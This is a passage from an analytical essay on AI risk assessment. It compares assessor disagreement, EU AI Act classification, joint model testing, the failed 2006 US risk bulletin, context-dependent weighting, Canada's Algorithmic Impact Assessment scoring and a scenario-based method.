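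The small share for weight is surprising, since weights seem to be where values conflict. If AI ratings follow the same pattern, a committee could spend years agreeing on weights and remove little of the disagreement. Weights might matter more for AI, though, because a general method would have to cover products that differ more than listed companies do.

An agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in the others too, so some of the disagreement over measurement had little to do with the indicators. This tendency explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Even if a standard listed the right categories and indicators, an assessor's general impression of a system could still influence each answer.

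Credit agencies agree so closely partly because they all predict the same event, a borrower's default. They also work from financial accounts whose format has converged over a century. This suggests that agreement depends heavily on a clearly defined outcome and common data, and few AI risks have either.

Companies pay for their own credit ratings, so they can shop around for a generous agency. The environmental and social ratings avoid this problem because investors pay for them. An AI provider that assesses its own product, or hires someone to do it, is in much the same position as a company buying a credit rating. If several methods are acceptable, the provider can also choose the one that gives the most favourable result.

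Three of the researchers who had measured this disagreement still opposed a standard rating. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argued that it would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate and nobody would have a reason to improve. The 2022 study had instead pointed to the benefits of harmonising what companies disclose and agreeing on a list of categories. The equivalent for AI would be to require every provider to publish the same facts about testing and incidents, while leaving assessors free to draw different conclusions.

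### Sorting AI systems into legal classes

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and a provider's duties depend on the level. Choosing a level is a much coarser judgement than giving a score, so it ought to be easier to do consistently. In the study *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, tested the draft rules on systems that companies use in functions such as human resources. The first batch of the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) gives the number of these systems as 106.

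The study classed 18% of the systems as high-risk and 42% as low-risk. It was unclear whether the other 40% were high-risk, so the true share in the sample could be anything from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases included systems for critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, where a wrong classification could do a good deal of damage.

A provider whose system is one of these unclear cases could adopt the lenient reading in good faith. If two such providers read the rules differently, one would bear all the costs of the high-risk duties and the other none, even if their products were nearly identical.

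Other German researchers reviewed a public list of AI products and projects with experts in law and computer science. The *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023) found that the April 2021 draft would regulate only about 30% of the systems, but that it was often unclear whether particular provisions applied. The two studies used different lists, and neither list was a representative sample, so they don't show that the groups would have disagreed about the same product.

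Both also used drafts of the Act, which lawmakers changed before it came into force in August 2024. The difficulty seems to remain in the final version. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) describe the classification scheme as complex to apply and say it requires legal and technical expertise. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, open for comment as a draft until 23 July 2026, add explanations and a list of practical examples.

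Examples are a simple way to improve agreement, because two assessors who interpret a definition differently may still agree that a product resembles one on the list. Diver's test of a rule, in which a sample of users apply it to the same cases, could show whether the examples in the guidelines have this effect. The assessors would work first with only the text of the law and then with the examples. Counting the unclear cases, as appliedAI did, shows where a careful reader hesitates but misses the cases in which two careful readers are both confident and disagree.

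### Testing the same model

Even a measurement that involves no legal interpretation can vary with the assessor. In November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that evaluate advanced AI, ran its first joint test. Its members tested a model and compared their methods. They also ran the model on two evaluation platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, according to the copy of the report published by NIST, the US standards institute.

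Their first finding was that small differences in method can greatly change the results. Two governments could therefore report different scores for the same model only because they tested it differently. Anyone who then estimates likelihood and severity from those scores must make further choices, which may also differ.

The network has since taken on harder cases. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), published under the network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, reports on tests for leaks of sensitive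 information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued a best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Its members had sensibly compared their methods on real models before they wrote down a common one, so they had at least some evidence of which differences mattered.

Risk assessments also vary in what they assume about attackers. A test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon has to assume something about that person's skills, money and time. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers often leave these assumptions unstated or specify them inconsistently. Two companies may then both report "low risk" when one has considered an amateur working alone and the other a government laboratory.

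Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing begins, using six attributes:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
- time available

Something similar happened with the ammonia plant, where much of the spread in results came from teams giving the same name to different scenarios. A standard could require assessors to describe the attacker they assumed without prescribing one for everyone. That would let readers see why two results differ, though it would not make the results agree.

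### One rulebook for every federal agency

In 2006 the US government came close to adopting common rules for risk assessments of almost everything it regulates. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House body that oversees federal agencies' budgets and regulations, thought that the quality of their assessments could improve. The Office of Management and Budget's *Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin* (2006) aimed to set "uniform, minimum standards" for assessments of risks to health, safety and the environment. Each assessment would have to:

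- state its objectives and what decision-makers needed to know
- summarise its scope, including the hazard and who or what it affected
- describe the risk in words and, whenever possible, in numbers, with a range of plausible estimates
- be objective, and give weight to studies according to their quality
- explain its critical assumptions and, where possible, calculate what would change under reasonable alternatives
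- include a summary that compared the risk with others familiar to its readers

A seventh standard required assessments used in analysing regulations to compare ways of reducing the risk. Nine more applied to "influential" assessments, meaning those with a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. The agency had to make sure other analysts could reproduce its results, and compare them with published work by qualified organisations. It had to give central, high and low estimates, quantify uncertainty where feasible, and show how the result varied across populations and with the choice of study or health effect. It also had to justify which effects it counted as harmful, discuss what research could settle the open questions, and respond to significant public comments.

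None of these rules set an acceptable level of risk. The bulletin was essentially a flexible process standard. It applied "to the extent appropriate", exempted most licensing decisions and let an agency head waive any requirement for a compelling reason.

*OMB and Risk Assessment* (Copeland, 2008), a report for Congress, describes the reactions to the bulletin. The US Chamber of Commerce welcomed it but regretted that nobody could enforce it in court. The Center for Progressive Reform wanted OMB to withdraw it, and pointed out that OMB employed mostly economists and budget analysts. An official from the Food and Drug Administration said that 92 of the agency's 109 safety alerts in 2005 would have counted as risk assessments, so the required analyses would have delayed them. The Environmental Protection Agency's science adviser thought his agency was fairly well prepared to comply, though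 he wanted clearer rules on exceptions. The Defense Department's representative supported the proposal.

### Bad drafting or a bad idea?

OMB and several agencies had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the draft bulletin. The review committee initially assumed it would suggest changes. In January 2007, the committee unanimously concluded in *Scientific Review of the Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin* that the bulletin was "fundamentally flawed" and recommended withdrawing it.

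Much of the criticism concerned this particular draft. The committee objected to the following faults, all of which a better text could have avoided:

- The bulletin defined a risk assessment as a document, and included partial analyses such as a study of exposure alone. Several of the standards made no sense for those, and the breadth of the definition was also what worried the drug regulators.
- Its definition of a harmful effect implied a visible illness, whereas public health agencies try to limit exposure well before anyone becomes ill.
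- Nearly all its examples came from human health. It neglected the failure of engineered structures, which matters greatly to agencies such as NASA and the Department of Energy.
- It asked assessors to analyse ways of reducing risk, which is traditionally part of risk management.
- Its goals put more emphasis on efficiency than on quality, although quality was its stated purpose.
- It divided assessments into "general" and "influential", even though an agency may not know in advance which kind it is producing.
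- It gave poor advice on communicating risk, and did not explain why licensing decisions were exempt.

Another complaint was that the bulletin standardised too little. When data are missing, assessors fall back on default assumptions, for example about how a chemical that harms rats would affect people. The National Research Council wanted consistent defaults and clear criteria for departing from them. Without such rules, it warned, people could more easily manipulate an assessment to reach a result chosen beforehand. The council was a critic of a single rulebook, but here it was making the same argument about lenient methods as the supporters of one.

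Redrafting would not have resolved the committee's objections to uniformity. Estimating the effect of a dose of a chemical raises different technical problems from estimating the chance that a dam collapses. The committee added that there are no all-purpose experts in risk assessment, and that most of the government's expertise was in the agencies or among the people they worked with. It concluded that a single detailed technical guide for all the agencies would be "difficult, if not impossible" to produce. OMB had tried to allow for variety with phrases such as "where appropriate", but the committee thought this unworkable too.

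A few objections fall between the two groups. For example, the bulletin's requirement for a central estimate can mislead when the main concern is an unusually sensitive group, such as children. OMB could have deleted the requirement, but each such deletion would have left the agencies with less guidance. This is the same conflict between how widely a method applies and how well it can settle questions, and it arose here well before anyone proposed a common limit on risk.

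The committee said the "most glaring omission" was that OMB had not established how well each agency already assessed risks, where each fell short, or what the new rules would cost and achieve. The committee judged the potential for harm to be very high, based on the agencies' comments and its own knowledge of their practices. It also did not measure how far the agencies' assessments disagreed. The agencies knew the work best but stood to lose some freedom, so their comments are weaker evidence than a trial would have been.

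### What survived

The National Research Council supported the aim of better and more objective assessments, and endorsed the calls to present data in a balanced way and justify conclusions explicitly. It recommended a new bulletin that set out goals and general principles. Agencies would then write technical guidance, have it peer-reviewed and set up procedures to make sure their staff followed it. OMB would check that the guidance covered the principles. Agencies that dealt with similar hazards would write common guidance. The committee therefore wanted consistency where the risks were alike, and thought the guidance could be much more detailed there.

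In September 2007 the government dropped the bulletin. *Updated Principles for Risk Analysis* (Dudley and Hays, 2007) reissued general principles from 1995 with references to newer guidance. Under these principles, for example, agencies should use the "best reasonably obtainable scientific information" and match the depth of an analysis to the importance of the decision.

Manufacturers and some of the bulletin's strongest critics supported the memorandum, partly because it required so little. Copeland observed that such statements could be harmless or could be used to block new regulations, depending on how OMB applied them. Two agencies could follow the principles and still produce results that nobody could compare. As of March 2008, OMB had not described how well the agencies were doing or what problem the principles were meant to correct.

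For AI, the episode is good evidence that rules about analysis and reporting can run into problems even when they do not set an acceptable level of risk. It is weaker evidence that a single AI procedure would fail, because the committee was reviewing a poor draft and its strongest conclusion about uniformity concerned detailed technical guidance. That conclusion does not rule out a common vocabulary, records and principles.

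AI also differs from the federal government's mixture of hazards, in some ways that favour a single procedure and others that count against it. Many AI products run on the same few general-purpose models, so one well-designed test could inform many assessments, whereas a study of a dam doesn't help assess a pesticide. But an AI procedure usually has to cover unfairness and loss of privacy as well as the injuries and environmental damage that OMB had in mind. The committee's remedy also relied on agencies with long experience of their own hazards. Medicine has regulators like that, but an industry that has just begun to use AI may have nobody ready to write the technical guidance.

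The evidence OMB lacked would be fairly easy to collect for AI. Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that any attempt to harmonise procedures should rest on benchmarks like theirs. A standards body could ask several teams to assess the same few AI products with their usual methods, and ask other teams to assess them with the draft standard. If the second group's results were no closer together than the first group's, the standard would have failed its purpose. If they were closer, the body would still need to monitor the products in use to learn whether the teams had converged on the right answer.

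## Context-dependence and the limits of fixed scores

Teams that use the same method may agree with each other and still misjudge a system because the method omits something about the setting. Context-dependence means that the risk of an AI system varies with its purpose, its users, the people it affects, and the safeguards, institutions and law around it. The term covers three claims, each of which creates a problem for a different part of a method.

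Context changes which harms are possible. A model that ranks texts can discriminate against people if an employer uses it to rank job applications, but not if a warehouse uses it to rank requests for spare parts. Any fixed list of hazards will therefore include irrelevant entries for some systems and miss real dangers in others.

Context also changes how likely or severe a harm is. When stroke software misses a bleed, a neuroradiologist reading the same scan will probably catch it, but a tired emergency doctor may not. A risk estimate from a hospital where neuroradiologists read the scans would therefore be too low for one that relies on emergency doctors, even though the hazard is the same.

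Context changes how much each harm should count. If a government uses a model to refuse someone a visa, that person has a strong claim to an explanation. Someone who gets a poor film recommendation has almost none, even if the two models are equally opaque. More data can correct a bad estimate, but someone still has to decide how much an explanation is worth and defend that decision.

### Moving a system to a new setting

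In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) coined the term "portability trap" for the mistake of moving a system from one social setting to another as if nothing had changed. The mistake is easy to make because programmers learn to write reusable code. But a definition of fairness that suits one setting can mislead or harm people in another.

They also described a "framing trap", in which the analysis covers the model but leaves out the people around it. Courts, for example, use models that score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Even if the scores are fair by some measure, judges may follow them for some defendants and override them for others, so the sentences may still be unfair. NICE's clinical experts worried similarly about doctors deferring to stroke software.

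These points are argued rather than measured, and they concern fairness more than risk in general. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, ran a small experiment that gives some idea of how a change of use affects assessors. They put 38 students into teams and gave each team one of three published assessment forms, from the Canadian government, the US government's Chief Information Officers Council and Microsoft. Every team assessed the same imaginary model, which could power a realistic video chatbot. Half the teams were told that it would conduct first interviews with job candidates, and the other half were told that users would choose what to do with it.

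Students assessing the job interview product more often picked fairness as the most urgent concern, while those assessing the open-ended chatbot more often picked safety or human autonomy. The forms also influenced their answers, which half the students changed after filling one in. Five students newly listed stereotyping as a top concern after Microsoft's form prompted them to consider it. Nobody who used the other forms did so. The class was small, the products were imaginary and the researchers ran no significance tests, so the numbers are only suggestive. Still, the result fits the idea that assessors notice what a form points them to, whether or not it matters most in that setting.

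Evidence from past accidents also does not always apply in new settings. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice in one country may or may not be a useful warning for a company building a chatbot in another. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that matches new AI products with relevant past incidents. The tool originally compared them on eight attributes, such as application domain, target users and scale. After 21 people familiar with AI tried it, the researchers added 13 more attributes, including the vulnerable groups affected, the jurisdiction and the safeguards already in place.

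The original eight attributes allow about 59 billion combinations, but the tool only has to learn a weight for each attribute, then add up the matches and a measure of how similar the descriptions are. An AI judge chose its recommendations over a generic baseline in 86.2% of comparisons before more attributes were added and 91.4% afterwards. The judging criteria also changed in between, so the difference doesn't show how much the extra attributes helped. A relevant incident is also only a starting point for estimating risk. The additions do suggest that even a careful first list of contextual features is likely to leave out things that users think important.

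### Twelve frameworks compared

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) systematically reviewed 16 AI risk assessment frameworks from governments, companies and other organisations. Many were questionnaires with no standard way to complete them or evaluate the answers, and they offered little guidance on reducing the risks they identified.

*A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks* (Schmitz, Mock and colleagues, 2024) examines aggregation, the step that combines different kinds of risk. Assessors often can't avoid this step, because reducing one risk can increase another. A more accurate model may reproduce real-world bias more faithfully, for example, or be harder to explain. If the risks can't all be brought down to the same low level, somebody has to set priorities.

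The researchers wanted frameworks from standards bodies, governments, industry associations and AI institutes, so they excluded company documents and purely academic proposals. They started with a database of AI policies kept by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and selected the jurisdictions with at least five laws, rules or similar policies on new technologies. They also searched the websites of the EU institutions and went through earlier reviews, including the one by Xia and colleagues. A framework qualified only if it gave some direction on combining risks, which ruled out bare lists of principles and questions with no means of evaluating the answers. Twelve remained, and the researchers compared four characteristics:

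- the notion of risk, including whether benefits count and how much risk the framework tolerates
- whether the context of use affects how the framework combines risks
- how far the framework puts numbers on risks, and whether these come from measurement or from rating scales
- whether its guidance on combining risks is detailed or only general

Many of the frameworks did not define risk precisely and used "risk" and "impact" interchangeably. Only NIST's AI Risk Management Framework included benefits in its notion of risk. Some frameworks aimed to minimise risk, while roughly as many encouraged accepting some risk for the sake of benefits. Two assessors using different frameworks could therefore disagree about whether the same system was acceptable.

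Most frameworks encouraged assessors to use numbers, and only four relied entirely on qualitative scales. But assessors mostly produced these numbers by choosing a description such as "moderate", which the framework converted into points. Few frameworks used countable quantities, such as the number of people whose rights a system affects.

The main finding concerns how context and detailed guidance went together. Every framework with only general guidance on combining risks let the context influence the result. The frameworks with complete, detailed rules had no way to adapt those rules to the context. Four frameworks gave a formula:

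- Germany's Data Ethics Commission and Britain's Alan Turing Institute both used the highest score on any kind of risk.
- A German scoring model known as VCIO used averages.
- Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment added up points and allowed a deduction.

None of them used weights that changed with the application.

This fits the argument that a method can't easily be both decisive and accurate in every setting, but the evidence comes from only four formulas. The comparison also shows only that nobody in the sample had written a detailed rule that adapts to context, not that nobody could. Schmitz and colleagues concluded that a fixed scheme for all applications cannot reflect such varied trade-offs. They described a weighted formula that reflects them as a subject for further research, and suggested that general standards should deal with technical failures while profiles for particular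 uses set the priorities.

### A fixed score and a reasoned argument

Two of the frameworks, both German, show what an assessor gains and loses at each extreme. One of them, VCIO (values, criteria, indicators, observables), breaks each value, such as transparency, into criteria, each criterion into indicators, and each indicator into observables, which are facts about the system or the organisation. Every observable has a fixed score, and fixed rules combine the scores up to the level of values. The assessor doesn't have to state what the system is for. Two people who agree on the observables will get the same result, and neither needs much time or specialist knowledge.

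The AI Assessment Catalog, from the Fraunhofer research institute IAIS, has a similar hierarchy, dividing trustworthiness into six dimensions and then into risk areas, objectives and criteria. But at the lowest level, the assessor has to choose metrics, explain why they suit the application, and argue that the measures in place are enough. The catalogue suggests metrics for some points, but it lets the assessor decide how much protection each dimension needs and has no formula for the overall result. This approach can fit a particular system far better, but it takes much more work, and two competent assessors may reach different conclusions.

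Schmitz and some of her co-authors also worked on the catalogue, so they had some reason to favour its approach. But they were fair to the rival VCIO model, pointing out that it describes compliance with values and is not meant to measure the risk of a specific system. Much of the trouble with simple scores probably starts when a buyer or regulator reads them as more than a description of compliance.

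Even a single dimension, such as transparency, can be hard to score the same way in every context. At a public charging station for electric cars, transparency might require only a sticker explaining that an AI model estimates the charging time. A standard could specify the sticker's size, colour and position, which an inspector could easily check. For software that helps doctors classify strokes from MRI scans, transparency requires at least detailed documentation of the system's limitations and the conditions in which it works. The nearest equivalent of the sticker's size would be the documentation's length. Length is a poor measure of transparency, because a provider could raise its score by adding pages that no doctor has time to read.

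### One model, two uses

Suppose an assessor rates the text-ranking model on a scale from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk), giving it 4 for fairness, 2 for robustness (how well it copes with unusual or hostile inputs) and 3 for transparency. The average is 3.0 and the maximum is 4, and both stay the same whatever the model is used for.

Weights change this, as they did for the text classifier that sorted job applications and fault reports. For ranking job applicants, fairness might get a weight of 0.6 and robustness and transparency 0.2 each, which gives a score of 3.4 (0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 3). For ranking spare-parts requests, fairness gets 0, robustness 0.8 and transparency 0.2, which gives 2.2. These scores fit the two uses better because the employer's is higher, reflecting the model's weakness in fairness, where an employer can do the most harm, and the warehouse's no longer includes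 a harm that can't occur there.

A second model, with the fairness and robustness scores swapped, makes the cost of ignoring context clearer.

| | Fairness | Robustness | Transparency | Average | Maximum | Weighted for job applicants | Weighted for spare parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 | 4 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Model B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.0 | 4 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

Models A and B tie on the fixed scores, so those scores give a buyer no basis for choosing between them. With the weights applied, B is clearly the better choice for the employer, and A is the better choice for the warehouse.

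The weights need to be justified, though. Suppose the employer may not use any system that scores above 3.2. If fairness has weight *w* and the other two risks share the rest equally, model A scores 2.5 + 1.5*w*. It fails with 3.4 when *w* is 0.6 and passes with 3.1 when *w* is 0.4. The model fails once *w* exceeds about 0.47, and no experiment can determine whether fairness deserves 45% or 50% of the total weight. An employer that has already bought model A is likely to argue for 45%, because the model passes at that weight.

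The tailored scores are also comparable only within one use, so the employer can compare 3.4 with 2.6 but not with the warehouse's 2.2. Because each set of weights adds up to 1, it shows only the relative importance of the risks. The calculation leaves out how much is at stake overall, so a score of 2.2 could describe a late delivery of screws or of ventilator parts. A regulator deciding which of the two systems to inspect first would need a separate measure of the stakes.

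Assessors can also account for context by rating the model's risks in a particular use and leaving the formula alone. An assessor at the warehouse would then give fairness a 1, and the plain average would drop to 2.0. A fixed formula can therefore reflect context, but the assessor still has to use expert judgement when choosing the ratings. Adjusting both the ratings and the weights can count the same thing twice. If model A's fairness rating is 4 partly because an unfair rejection seriously harms an applicant, giving fairness a large weight for the same reason exaggerates the difference.

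### Canada's points system

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is one of the few fixed schemes that a national government has used for years. A 2019 directive requires federal departments to complete it before putting into production a system that makes or supports administrative decisions. New systems have had to comply since April 2020, and existing ones had until 24 June 2026, according to *SCITUS* (2026).

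The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page gives the current scoring rules. A project team answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
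| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails and ways to challenge a decision. The team deducts 15% from its risk score only if it gets at least 80% of these points. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that.

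The level determines which requirements a system must meet. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps prioritise work on claims show a risk score of 30, which put it at Level I. The system therefore needed no peer review, no notice to the people affected and no gender-based analysis. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

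Preparation takes some time, because departments must consult their lawyers and the Secretariat recommends a team with several kinds of expertise. The procedure still requires few resources, and the team gets its level and a list of duties as soon as it finishes.

The weights are fixed, however, and have some odd effects. The questions about data are worth slightly more than the questions about impact. A project with the worst possible answer to every impact question, and no points for anything else, would score 31% and land in Level II, "moderate impact". No real project would score zero in every other area, but the example shows that the label can greatly understate the harm. Level III begins at 51%, or roughly 86 points, and at least 34 of those must come from other questions.

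Context does affect the score. For example, teams get points if the project serves disadvantaged groups. But Schmitz and colleagues observed that the version of the tool they studied adds the points for context to the total without changing how much the other answers count. Serving a disadvantaged group therefore adds the same number of points whether the system decides who gets a benefit or sorts the post. In effect, the formula leaves out interactions between features of the context.

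The deduction for mitigation applies all at once when a project passes a threshold. A project with 90 risk points (53%) and 61 mitigation points is at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, it passes the 80% mark, its risk score falls to 76.5 (45%), and it drops to Level II. A single point, perhaps for one more documented procedure, can therefore remove the requirement that a human make the final decision.

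A team that doesn't know the answer to a question must select the lowest-scoring option, so ignorance makes a project look safer. If the team on that same project could not yet answer questions that would have earned it 10 points, the project would score 47% and come out at Level II without any mitigation. Departments must complete the assessment again before the system goes into production, which should correct this if the team has learned more by then. Giving unknown answers the highest score would have been more cautious, though it might have put nearly every early project in the upper levels.

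The government has also kept revising the scale, for good reasons. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 risk questions worth 126 points. A score of 40 was then 32% of the maximum, which is in Level II, and is now 24%, which is in Level I. The same project would probably score more points today because it would have more questions to answer, but a reader still can't compare an old result with a new one without checking the version.

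### How the Canadian assessment has worked

By 2024, five years after the launch of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, departments had published only 18 assessments, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found 409 systems in Canada's first federal register of AI systems, which appeared in November 2025. The two figures don't give a rate of compliance, since 86% of the registered systems were for internal use and many may fall outside the directive. But the government evidently saw a problem, as the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making Consultation Survey Questions* included a goal to increase compliance and verify it.

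Several students who used the Canadian form in Johnson and Heidari's experiment did not understand how the tool calculated its scores or what they meant. One wanted to go back through a finished draft to see which other answers would have produced a lower score. That would help an honest team understand its result, but it would be even more useful to a team willing to change its answers dishonestly to get a lower score. Another student noticed that many mitigation questions concerned whether a procedure existed and accepted an in-house one, without specifying what it had to contain.

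The most detailed evidence on fit comes from software that Canada's immigration department uses to sort temporary visa applications by complexity. The software can approve an applicant's eligibility in simple cases, but only officers can refuse an application, and they don't see the rules the software used. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's assessment of this system with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

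The assessment came out at Level II. The department rated the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", saying that the software only sorts applications, automates only positive decisions and follows the law. Applicants described refusals and delays that disrupted jobs, weddings and family plans. One woman learned that she was pregnant after her parents and brother had failed to get visas for a summer visit. She applied again for her parents so they could help, but worried that another refusal would hurt their later chances. Others reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390.

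Part of the gap comes from disagreement about what the department was supposed to assess. A modest rating is defensible for the sorting software alone, because an officer makes every refusal. The stakes are higher if the assessment covers the whole visa process, including the software, since the sorting may affect who waits longest. The framing trap is relevant here because the rating depends on where the assessor draws the boundary.

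The Reddit posts are limited evidence. Only three of the 42 topics that the researchers identified were specifically about temporary visas, and these made up about 5% of some 3,200 posts. People with bad experiences are probably more likely to post. The applicants also could not know whether the software had affected their case, so the posts show how much visa decisions matter, but not that the software did any harm.

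The form made such things hard to record because only nine of its 65 risk questions called for a long written answer. Das and colleagues found little in the assessment about which features the software used, how it defined complexity or how the sorting affected waiting times. Some of the missing detail was in a separate peer review by Canada's National Research Council. Its reviewers identified the model as a decision tree, praised its transparency and recommended trying more complex models. The department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. Adding an expert review to a questionnaire can evidently recover some of the context that the score leaves out, though these reviewers mostly examined the modelling and not the applicants' side.

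In June 2025 the Canadian government added more detailed questions to the tool and more space to explain impacts and mitigations, according to its *Progress on AI in government* page. Longer explanations should help the assessment fit each system's context, but they take longer to write and read, and the formula can't score them. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the team that runs the tool calls it a work in progress.

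### Rights in a single sum

Adding up points also raises an objection of principle. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the law professor Margot Kaminski questioned whether risk regulation suits AI at all. Risk analysts tend to prefer numbers and society-wide totals. Kaminski argued that nobody can properly quantify the violation of a fundamental right. She also argued that a total lets society offset one group's losses against another's gains while neglecting the individuals who are harmed and what they are owed.

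Measuring effects in a common unit and accounting for how they are distributed are different problems, as a hypothetical visa system shows. Suppose that sorting applications saves 100,000 people ten days each and wrongly delays 500 people by 200 days each. Both effects are measured in days, so they can be compared directly. The system saves a million days and loses 100,000. But each of the 500 people loses more than six months and may miss a birth or a funeral, and the totals would be the same whether they were a random selection of applicants or all came from one country. If they all came from one country, the assessor would also have to decide how many days of waiting equal one case of discrimination, which is a measurement problem.

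The usual reply is that any decision involves such trades. Running the system makes some people wait longer, but not running it would make nearly everyone else wait longer. The department makes this trade even if it declines to put a number on discrimination, and leaving the number out may hide the trade from the people affected, who could at least dispute a published weight.

This reply is right about the trade-off but doesn't show that a single sum is the best way to make it. The department could cap the delay for each applicant, offer a quick appeal, compensate people for errors and forbid sorting by nationality. None of these measures would appear in the total, and they would do more for the 500 than a better estimate of the average benefit. Assessors can therefore put numbers on some harms and still treat certain rights as limits that no benefit can outweigh.

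The Data Ethics Commission and the Turing Institute take the highest score. Under a rule like this, a system that scores 4 for its effect on rights stays at 4 however well it does elsewhere. But the rule doesn't help when two rights conflict. For instance, an employer may need to collect data on applicants' ethnicity to check whether a hiring tool is fair. If that lowers the fairness risk from 4 to 2 and raises the privacy risk from 2 to 4, the maximum is 4 before and after, and the employer still doesn't know whether to collect the data.

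### Building a scenario for each system

In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) proposed a method meant to account for context and still produce a definite risk category. They were writing about drafts of the EU's AI Act, which assigned systems to risk levels mainly by area of use, such as education or policing. They thought this would make the rules too strict for some systems and too lenient for others. Their method borrows from climate change research, where the damage from a flood depends on the amount of rain, who lives in the valley and how good the defences are.

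The assessor describes a realistic scenario using four inputs. Novelli and colleagues illustrate them with software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend:

- Hazard is the source of possible harm, such as poor training data or a model that nobody can interpret.
- Exposure is what the hazard could damage, including the defendants themselves and principles such as equality and the right to a defence.
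- Vulnerability is what makes the damage more likely or worse, such as poverty, existing discrimination, or judges who don't understand the software's limits.
- Response is what already reduces the risk, such as human oversight or a rule against using postcodes that stand in for ethnicity.

Each input has several causes, which the researchers call drivers, and the assessor also considers how these drivers interact. Bad data does more damage if the model is opaque, because nobody can spot the errors, and more still if the court already treats some groups unfairly. The assessor then estimates likelihood from the hazards and responses, and severity from the hazards, exposure and vulnerability. A grid converts the two into one of the Act's four categories: minimal, limited, high or unacceptable risk.

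The last step is to check whether the category is proportionate, using a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. It compares what the restrictions would cost with what they would protect:

W = (I × Wₓ) / (C × Wᵧ)

I is how severely the restrictions interfere with the value that the system serves, and C is how important it is in this scenario to protect the competing value. Wₓ and Wᵧ are the general weights of the two values. Each quantity takes a value of 1, 2, 4 or 16. Novelli and colleagues suggest that a result between 1 and 4 is acceptable. Below 1, the restrictions are too weak, and above 4, they harm the first value far more than they protect the second. The range extends above 1 because the researchers follow a British safety principle that requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

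In Novelli and colleagues' example, the software's category is "unacceptable", so the law would ban it. The ban interferes heavily with public safety, which gives a score of 16, multiplied by public safety's general weight of 4 to make 64. The competing principle, criminal culpability, has an importance of 4 and a weight of 4, which make 16. Dividing 64 by 16 gives 4, and the ban narrowly stands. If the importance of culpability were 2, the result would be 8 and the ban would be disproportionate. A one-step change in a single score therefore determines whether courts may use the software, and the method provides no way to tell which score is correct. Novelli and colleagues accept that nobody can assign compulsory numbers to fundamental rights in advance, and say that assessors could make the same comparisons without numbers.

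The grid has a similar weakness. Its lowest likelihood band runs from 0 to 20%, and major harm in that band counts as limited risk, a category that carries only light transparency duties. A 15% chance of major harm is not a limited risk in the ordinary sense. The researchers note that others might draw the grid differently, and this fault would be easy to fix. But someone would still have to choose the bands, and a carefully built scenario would still be scored with a table as crude as the ones it was supposed to improve on.

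The method mostly improves the description of risk. An assessor who works through the four inputs has to find out who the defendants are and what the judges understand, which a category based on area of use leaves out. The analysis also helps identify remedies. If most of the risk comes from judges who trust the software too much, training them may do more good than improving the model. One system can also fall into different categories in different settings, so a court with strong safeguards doesn't bear the same burden as one with none.

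The method would require considerable work. If each of the four inputs had only five drivers, an assessor would have to consider 20 drivers and 190 pairs that might interact, plus outside factors such as unclear liability law. Novelli and colleagues admit that such detail could complicate the Act's procedures, give companies too little guidance and deter investment in the short run. They expect later savings because fewer harmless systems would face strict rules, but they offer no figures. They also accept that enforcement could differ somewhat between countries if national authorities built the scenarios, although the European Commission and the EU's Court of Justice would supervise them.

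To make the method easier to run, they suggest that the Commission list the main drivers for each area of use and set the general weights of the principles. A court assessing reoffending software would then need to work out only how the listed drivers apply to its case. This would save time and make results easier to compare, but it would bring back some of the rigidity that the method was meant to remove. The reoffending example uses assumed numbers, so it does not show how often two assessors with the same list would put the same software in the same category.

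## Models whose use is not known in advance

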